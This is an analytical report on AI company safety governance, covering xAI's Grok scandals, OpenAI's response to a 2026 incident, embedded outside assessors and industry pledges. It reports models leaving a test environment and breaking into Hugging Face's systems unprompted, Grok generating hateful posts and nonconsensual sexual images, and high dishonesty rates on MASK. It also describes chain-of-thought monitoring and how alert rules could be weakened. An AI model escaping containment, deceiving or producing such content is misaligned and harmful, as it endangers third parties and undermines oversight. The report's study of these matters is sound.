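Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has run it without any body comparable to Anthropic's trustees, who share some power with the founders who helped choose them. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. Musk bought X, then called Twitter, in 2022 and merged it into xAI in March 2025. Grok caused four public scandals in about a year. If public attention alone produced lasting safeguards, xAI should have more of them than its rivals.

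### The altered instructions of 2025

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives from its operator before each conversation. In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder who led engineering, said a recently hired employee had added it without asking. xAI removed the line but announced no new rule, although by Babuschkin's account one employee could change what Grok told millions of people.

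Another incident began on 14 May, when Grok spent several hours inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often raised, into replies on unrelated topics such as baseball. Late the next day xAI blamed an unauthorised change that had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

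xAI published the prompts almost immediately, and outsiders made use of them. In early July they could read a new line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok produced posts that praised Hitler, mocked people with Jewish surnames and used the name "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line and briefly stopped Grok from replying in text.

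Four days later the company apologised. It said that outdated code, active for 16 hours, had instructed Grok to match the tone of users' posts and not to worry about causing offence. xAI deleted the code and published a revised prompt. Because the fault, by xAI's account, lay partly in this code, a reader of the published prompt could have missed it.

The monitoring xAI had promised did not work well. Staff watching day and night should have caught the problem in less than 16 hours, although the worst posts may have come late in that period. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI broke its promise by not reviewing the July changes or reviewed them to little effect. Review also works better against a rogue employee than against the owner. Musk had complained in June about Grok's reliance on mainstream media and announced on 4 July that Grok had improved significantly. An employee asked to approve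 a less cautious prompt that week would have known what he wanted.

The episode had few consequences for xAI. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked. But six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X the day after the posts without giving a reason, and no new safety rule followed her departure.

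### A safety framework six months late

xAI had also promised, in the commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit of May 2024, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It met the date with an eight-page draft that applied only to future models not yet in development. The draft set a new deadline of three months for a revised version, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed it. In July the company released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The finished framework appeared on 20 August.

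Unusually, this framework contains numerical limits. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons. The model also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Grok 4 gave dishonest answers about 43% of the time, and Grok 4.1, which followed in November, did so up to 49% of the time. The limit let xAI release a model that was less honest than its predecessor, and it is hard to find any decision that the limit changed.

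Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called the framework "dreadful" and argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with whether a model might cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, gave xAI a D for safety in both July and December 2025, when the best grade was a C+. Even a much stronger framework of this type would probably not have prevented the Grok scandals, because it dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not hateful posts or sexual images.

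### Sexualised images of real people

X opened Grok's image editing to all its users in December 2025, according to the Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask it to remove the person's clothes. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that some 23,000 images sexualised children.

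X first limited the tool to paying subscribers, which a spokesman for Britain's prime minister called insulting to victims. On 14 January, about two weeks into the public outcry, it announced a block for everyone on the "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (quoted in PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*). Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok in the preceding days, and the British regulator had opened a case. X had responded to bad press alone with a paywall and announced the wider restriction after governments had begun to cut off access, which suggests that the blocks mattered.

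Within days, reporters showed that the separate Grok app still made such images. Reuters then had nine of its journalists submit photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and for 29 of 43 (67%) near the end of the month. Rival chatbots refused the same or similar requests. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated the Reuters finding in October, but the tests date from January, and xAI may have fixed the problem since.

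### The company's defence

xAI blamed individual employees for the February and May 2025 incidents, but in 2026 it blamed users. Musk wrote in January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In November the company, by then a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the Associated Press that sexual content involving minors was abhorrent and that nonconsensual explicit images of real people had no place in Grok. Rankin reports that the company said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

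Rivals' refusals suggest that xAI could have blocked far more of the early requests, which needed no special skill. Users did type those requests, and no image generator can stop every determined abuser. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon accuse xAI of deliberately removing standard safeguards and marketing a "spicy mode" to win users, but they still have to prove this in court.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that xAI's team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Musk has replied to such criticism that safety is everyone's job at his companies and does not belong in a separate department. Small, integrated teams can work well, but nobody outside the company can check whether this one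 did.

### The departing founders and the move to SpaceX

Musk started xAI with 11 cofounders. Babuschkin left in August 2025, saying he wanted to fund AI safety research. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within days of each other in February 2026, and by the end of March all 11 had left, according to press reports. Musk said xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it.

The minicomputer study by Virany and colleagues gave some reason to expect that turnover on this scale would lead to reform, even under the same chief executive. xAI did reorganise, but no new safety rule is publicly linked to the departures. The founders left at different times between mid-2024 and March 2026, mostly with friendly messages, and none is known to have demanded a safeguard as a condition of staying. Their replacements owed their jobs to Musk. In February an anonymous former employee told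 The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. This is one person's view, though the reported size of the safety team makes it more credible.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, and no official had the leverage over the sale that two attorneys general had over OpenAI's conversion. xAI began as a Nevada public benefit corporation, which might have provided some legal leverage, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. CNBC found the change in state records more than a year later. Neither the merger nor the announcements around it included new safety terms. Musk did sign the White House accord of September 2026, along with rival developers.

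The merger may have strengthened outside enforcement by accident. Virginia and Oregon could name SpaceX, which has far more money than xAI had, as a defendant. European fines can depend on the turnover of a whole corporate group, so a larger group faces a larger maximum fine.

### Open cases in Britain and the United States

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating X on 12 January 2026. Three days later it called the new limits on Grok a "welcome development" but kept the case open, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation.

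The Online Safety Act imposes duties on platforms where users share content. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded on 3 February that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom could pursue X for spreading the images but not xAI for the tool that made them. Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X in February and March using accounts and devices the regulator controlled.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that the regulator has narrowed the case to illegal content and has made no finding. During the inquiry, Ofcom discovered that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from children. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside. The problem was unrelated to the Grok images, but the quick fix shows what an open case can achieve when a company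 can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and a court can order internet providers to block its site.

In May 2026, X also promised Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist posts faster and submit quarterly figures. The News International reports that X met the agreed targets in its first quarter, though Ofcom still had serious concerns about the results. Unlike xAI's promises of May 2025, this one included a numerical target, and Ofcom was entitled to ask for the figures.

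California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of xAI in mid-January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter on the 16th. He demanded an end to the creation and distribution of such images and gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing in response (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). CalMatters (2026) reports that one law he relied on, about pornographic deepfakes, had been in force for only two weeks, and that Bonta acknowledged the steps xAI had already taken. He does not appear to have sued over the images since, although he sued OpenAI in November over a different incident.

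Officials elsewhere wanted more than a halt. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* describes a joint letter in which more than a dozen attorneys general asked xAI to remove the existing images and to let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content. The second request would have given the people in the photographs some control, but the letter had no legal force. Virginia and Oregon went to court on 23 November under their consumer protection laws, and both cases are at an early stage.

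### The European case and the ban on nudification apps

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists sexually explicit fakes and possible child abuse material among those risks. By early December the Commission had not reached a decision.

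Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X had published under the act mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The act lets companies write the first assessment of their own risks, so a company can make its report look reassuring by leaving out its riskiest product.

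A decision against X would also have political consequences. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue check marks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's challenge to that fine in an EU court. The Commission says it will defend the fine, but an enforcer that expects this kind of retaliation may hesitate to impose another.

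European legislators acted faster than the investigators. The Commission had proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it, and legislators were negotiating them when the Grok scandal broke. They added a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Kingdon's theory would predict this use of a bill already under negotiation. The same law weakened protection elsewhere by postponing the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

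The EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers apps built to undress people in images, but according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, companies also may not sell a system without reasonable safety measures against such images, which could apply to a general tool such as Grok. Unlike Ofcom's powers, the ban applies to the developer. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. SpaceX reportedly had revenue of about $15 billion in 2025, so a fine based on the whole group could exceed $1 billion. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

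Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The week before, members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on guidelines for how the ban applies, so companies can still argue about what counts as a reasonable safety measure.

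Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not fully enforced the Digital Services Act. Her point is fair about X, but the Act regulates platforms by their size and the risks they assess, whereas the ban also covers a standalone app with few users.

### The five questions

| Question | Prompt review and monitoring, May 2025 | Safety framework, August 2025 | Limits on image editing, January 2026 | EU ban, December 2026 |
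|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody outside xAI | Since January 2026, California's attorney general, if xAI breaks its own text | xAI; regulators only where the images break a law | National authorities, the EU's AI Office, and victims in court |
| Who can change it? | xAI's management, and so Musk | The same | The same | EU legislators |
| Can outsiders see whether xAI keeps it? | They can read the published prompts but not the reviews | In part; xAI publishes some scores | Yes, by testing Grok | Yes, by testing Grok |
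| What does a breach cost? | Bad press | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | Lawsuits, investigations and blocks by some countries | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Has it held when keeping it was costly? | No, in July 2025 | No sign that it delayed a release | Not in the first weeks; later tests are scarce | Too early to know |

The promises of review and monitoring had little substance. Publishing the prompts was more useful because outsiders could trace part of the July failure to a specific line, but xAI could stop publishing them at any time. The framework is not known to have changed any release.

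None of the four scandals gave anyone inside xAI a veto, a board seat or a right to information. Musk could not lose his job over them, no faction had the votes to bargain with him, and the people who might have objected left one at a time. The firmest limits on Grok came from governments that could block it or fine its owner. Most of those governments have not yet ruled on what happened in January. The first real test of the EU's ban will come when a regulator has to decide whether Grok's safeguards are reasonable.

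## OpenAI: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the outside assessors

None of the Grok scandals led xAI to let outsiders examine its work. OpenAI promised to allow such examination after a more serious incident in July 2026, when some of its models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to do this. Within four months, OpenAI had paused some training, written new monitoring rules and signed agreements with four groups of outside assessors.

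### Changes before and after the disclosure

Earlier in July, before the incident became public, leaders of OpenAI's safety work left and the company merged safety with research. These changes therefore can't have been a response to public criticism of the incident.

A reasonable argument for such a merger is that safety staff who work beside the people training a model may find problems sooner. But they may also come to depend on the managers whose projects they check, as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The earlier arrangement had also failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed warning signs in late May, and some early signals should have led to a faster response.

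Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack and had deliberately switched off safeguards that its public products use. The company placed strict controls on its research systems, although this slowed research, and began briefing its Safety and Security Committee on them. On 28 July it said that it had shut down the unreleased model involved and barred researchers from using it. The next day it said that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, were assessing the models' behaviour and would publish their findings and the terms of their work.

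Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences.

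The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, the group behind its safety framework. OpenAI denied it. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because people can keep doing the same work after their team is merged into a larger group. But outsiders can follow a named team more easily than a function spread across a research division, because reporters can find out if the team's head resigns or its staff shrinks.

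### The plan of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. OpenAI also described what it was changing.

The most expensive measure was pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. By late August OpenAI was slowly restarting some research under new controls, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI described the cost and delay as significant but gave no figures.

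OpenAI stopped some training, apparently by its own choice, whereas Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it dropped in February, is not known to have stopped any. But OpenAI also decides when to restart. It said it wanted more evidence that its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend, but did not say what evidence would be enough.

The monitoring rules should outlast the pause. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, during all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the model can use tools. The rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. For the more powerful Astra models, it also covers other work with tools.

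When a monitor detects dangerous behaviour, it pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is well designed because the activity stops if they are unsure. Usually, a worried engineer has to persuade a manager that the danger is real while the run continues. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

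The weak point is that OpenAI can change the definition of a severe alert. If the monitors raised ten such alerts a week, nine of them false, and each took two hours to investigate, staff would repeatedly halt their work for false alarms and would soon want a narrower definition. OpenAI could then adopt one, and the 30-minute rule would apply to fewer cases without any change to its wording.

On 18 November OpenAI published a broader account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It covers isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use, and protections for the public. It also has a section on incident response and disclosure. By then OpenAI was presenting such measures as normal practice, which makes them a little harder to drop quietly than emergency steps.

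All of this is still company policy. California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer for breaking its published safety framework, but a rule announced in a blog post probably falls outside that law until the company adds it to the framework. A company that announces a precise rule, such as the 30-minute one, and then ignores it still takes some legal risk, because officials could use the announcement against it. The lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November relies partly on what OpenAI had told the public about its safeguards.

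### A promise to match Anthropic

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent assessors work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September, 53 days after it disclosed its part in the incident. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

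Google and Anthropic had both pointed to competitors when they weakened their commitments, but in this case a competitor's promise led OpenAI to make a stronger one. Matching a promise requires almost no immediate action, though, and Altman had not yet had to decide which files and people the assessors would see.

Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explained on 29 September why such access matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An assessor who can only question the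 model will learn little about these procedures.

By then OpenAI had published its own view of the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), published on 22 September, described four areas for assessment and seven principles. The first area was the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supported the argument and whether staff had followed its conditions. OpenAI expected several assessors to divide the work by expertise. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

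Ten days after Altman made his pledge, its scope was already narrowing. Specialists with separate assignments can examine their own areas in depth, but they might not be free to follow a problem from one part of the company to another.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). In its first statement, the company said they had broken its rules for handling such information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

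The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports their side, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

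OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear policy violations and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can share more than a policy allows while sincerely trying to help an investigation, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI has not made the findings of its investigation public, though they might settle the matter.

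OpenAI's written protections for staff are unlikely to settle the question either. According to the company's published summary, its policy on raising concerns bans retaliation and confirms the right to report to government agencies. METR is a private nonprofit, so giving it information is not a report to the government, even if OpenAI has invited METR in.

Whatever OpenAI's motives were, the dismissals affect later assessments. Assessors learn a great deal from staff who mention a test that went badly or a warning that a manager ignored. Employees who saw three colleagues dismissed, at least one of them over contact with an assessor, have reason not to mention such things. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement over safety.

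In 2024 OpenAI dropped the exit terms that had kept former employees quiet, which is probably partly why the three could argue their case in public.

### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

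A first result followed on 5 November, from METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

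Readers could not check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information it removed could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

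The redactions are troubling, but they may be a consequence of deep access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a shorter exercise at four companies including OpenAI, mentions almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Assessors with more access will see more information that a company wants to keep from its rivals. Without the right to disclose what was missing, METR would have had to publish a report that looked better supported than it was, or not publish at all.

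The report was also a fairly easy test for Anthropic. It came out two weeks before the company's shares began trading, when bad news would have been expensive, but investors may well have liked hearing that its models were improving faster. A harder test would be whether METR is free to publish a finding that Anthropic had ignored a dangerous result.

### What OpenAI signed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols on matters such as scope, staff interviews, conflicts of interest and publication.

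Each assessor will examine a different subject. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review some of the company's internal alignment tests.

Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

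Transluce has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, starting in early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and will report which requests OpenAI granted and which it refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

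Taken literally, Altman's phrase implies broad access to internal systems, including messages between staff, and freedom to talk to colleagues without asking first. It also suggests a stay longer than a few weeks. But it sets no standard for publication, so it gives little basis for judging whether the November terms on redaction and delay fell short. METR's position at Anthropic is a more useful comparison on those points.

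| Term | OpenAI's pilots | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor | Risk assessments; the first covered AI's effect on the speed of research |
| Length | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | About eleven weeks for the first report |
| Access | Selected models, records and documents; no internal Slack | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools |
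| Staff interviews | Limited; Apollo needs OpenAI's approval or involvement | About fifteen for the first report |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information | Anthropic can require redactions, and removed most of the key evidence from the first report |
| Delay | OpenAI can ask for time before publication | The first report appeared a week after the work ended |
| Describing limits | Transluce and Apollo may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions | METR may do the same |

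The pilots differ most from ordinary employment in their rules on talking to staff. Apollo may speak freely only with people whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, MPR News reports, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

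The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken and a report should not rest on gossip. The rule about approaches is harder to defend because a researcher can't warn an assessor about a manager without the company finding out. After October, a researcher with such a warning will probably stay silent.

### Progress or retreat

Mowshowitz thinks both descriptions are correct. He welcomes credible partners and useful investigations that nobody forced OpenAI to accept, but says the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

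OpenAI was perhaps less free than he suggests. It had signed the White House accord of September 2026, which it cites as the basis for the pilots, and officials in two states were investigating the incident. Still, no official had told it to let Apollo read its training records.

The pilots improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm or add to the evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The new assessors will also examine how OpenAI trains its models and how it uses them internally, which is where the Hugging Face incident began. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, told critics that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company adds that no standards exist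 yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Part of the advance is smaller than it looks, however, because OpenAI had already given an outsider access to its most capable internal model and the raw chain of thought in METR's exercise of February and March 2026.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues that the pilots fall far short of the pledge. By her count, only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told MPR News that staff help an assessor find blind spots. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but left out Altman's stronger pledge, which he reads as a sign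 that the company is backing away from it.

Apollo Research, one of the assessors, now agrees with much of this criticism. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a conclusion. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a study of training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI may see the narrower task as the first of the planned stages. Either way, the right to describe limits has already proved useful, since Apollo was able to complain in public less than three weeks after the announcement.

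Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This restriction deserves more attention than the missing Slack messages, because the model most involved in the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model this winter, it would have to leave the finding out of its public report.

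The Safety and Security Committee will, however, receive the unredacted report. OpenAI promised two attorneys general that this committee would keep its power to halt releases. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. A finding hidden from the public can therefore still have an effect, as INPO's secret plant grades did, but the committee is less independent than a nuclear regulator because it shares members with the corporation's board.

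Assessors also have a reason to soften their criticism. OpenAI decides whether to invite them back, and Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027. An organisation that publishes a damaging report in January may wait longer for its next agreement. Refusing payment helps, but access matters more than money to a group that exists to study these models. Assessors could write more freely if their access did not depend on the company's goodwill, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such an arrangement.

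The pilots are, on balance, worth having, but the pledge remains unfulfilled. OpenAI could have signed the same contracts and said they were a first step towards what Altman had promised. Instead, it cited only the accord, which made the September pledge easier to forget.

### The five questions

| Question | Monitoring and stop rules, August | Altman's pledge, September | OpenAI's pilots, November | METR's access at Anthropic |
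|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it? | OpenAI; officials only if its public statements prove misleading | Nobody | The assessors, under their agreements; Transluce can appeal to the committee | METR, mainly by publishing or leaving |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI's management | Altman | Both sides, but OpenAI decides on further access and renewal | Probably Anthropic, at the risk of losing METR |
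| Can outsiders see whether the company keeps it? | Hardly; alerts and pauses are internal | Yes, by comparing it with the signed terms | In part; assessors can describe restrictions | In part; METR can say what Anthropic removed |
| What does a breach cost? | Bad press, and possibly a lawsuit | Bad press | A critical report, or an assessor that walks out | The same |
| Has it held when keeping it was costly? | No public test; the separate training pause was costly | Not so far | Too early, though Apollo already objects | One report published, with heavy redactions |

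Altman's pledge was never binding, and it weakened as soon as lawyers had to turn it into contract terms. It still had some effect, because critics and assessors could judge the contracts against it. The contracts bind OpenAI more firmly, but only for a short time. Transluce's pilot should end in January 2027, and after that OpenAI will owe Transluce little unless the two agree on the larger assessment they have discussed.

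## The White House accord of September 2026 and the joint pledges before it

OpenAI cited the White House accord of September 2026 as its basis for letting outside assessors in. The accord came out of an industry-wide window for commitments. When the public becomes alarmed about AI in general, a government can call the leading developers together and ask for the same promises on the same day. Joint promises also weaken companies' most common excuse for dropping a safeguard, that their rivals never adopted it. Governments had already sought joint promises twice, in 2023 and 2024.

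### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first joint pledges followed the release of ChatGPT and several months of public warnings from AI researchers. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside help, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy them and run the model. The remaining commitments were to invite reports of flaws, label AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as disease. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

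The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, several of which applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. But the companies said they meant to keep the promises until regulations covering much the same issues took effect.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The early signatories generally did better than those that joined later. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

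A zero on this rubric means a company published nothing that met the criteria. Its security may still have been good, and there are sensible reasons not to describe it in detail. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company that sells software has commercial reasons to test it and to pay people who find flaws. The study is better evidence about openness than about safety, but outsiders could check these promises only through what companies disclosed.

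### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The second round of pledges was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

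This promise had a deadline and required a public document, so anyone could check whether a company had kept it. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks, including xAI, which was about six months late. The companies that published nothing faced no visible consequences.

Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would accept or defined the capabilities at which they would stop development, although they had promised something close to the latter in Seoul. SaferAI's standard is demanding, and nuclear or aviation firms took decades to meet it. The scores also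 don't measure whether a company follows its framework, because SaferAI graded the documents.

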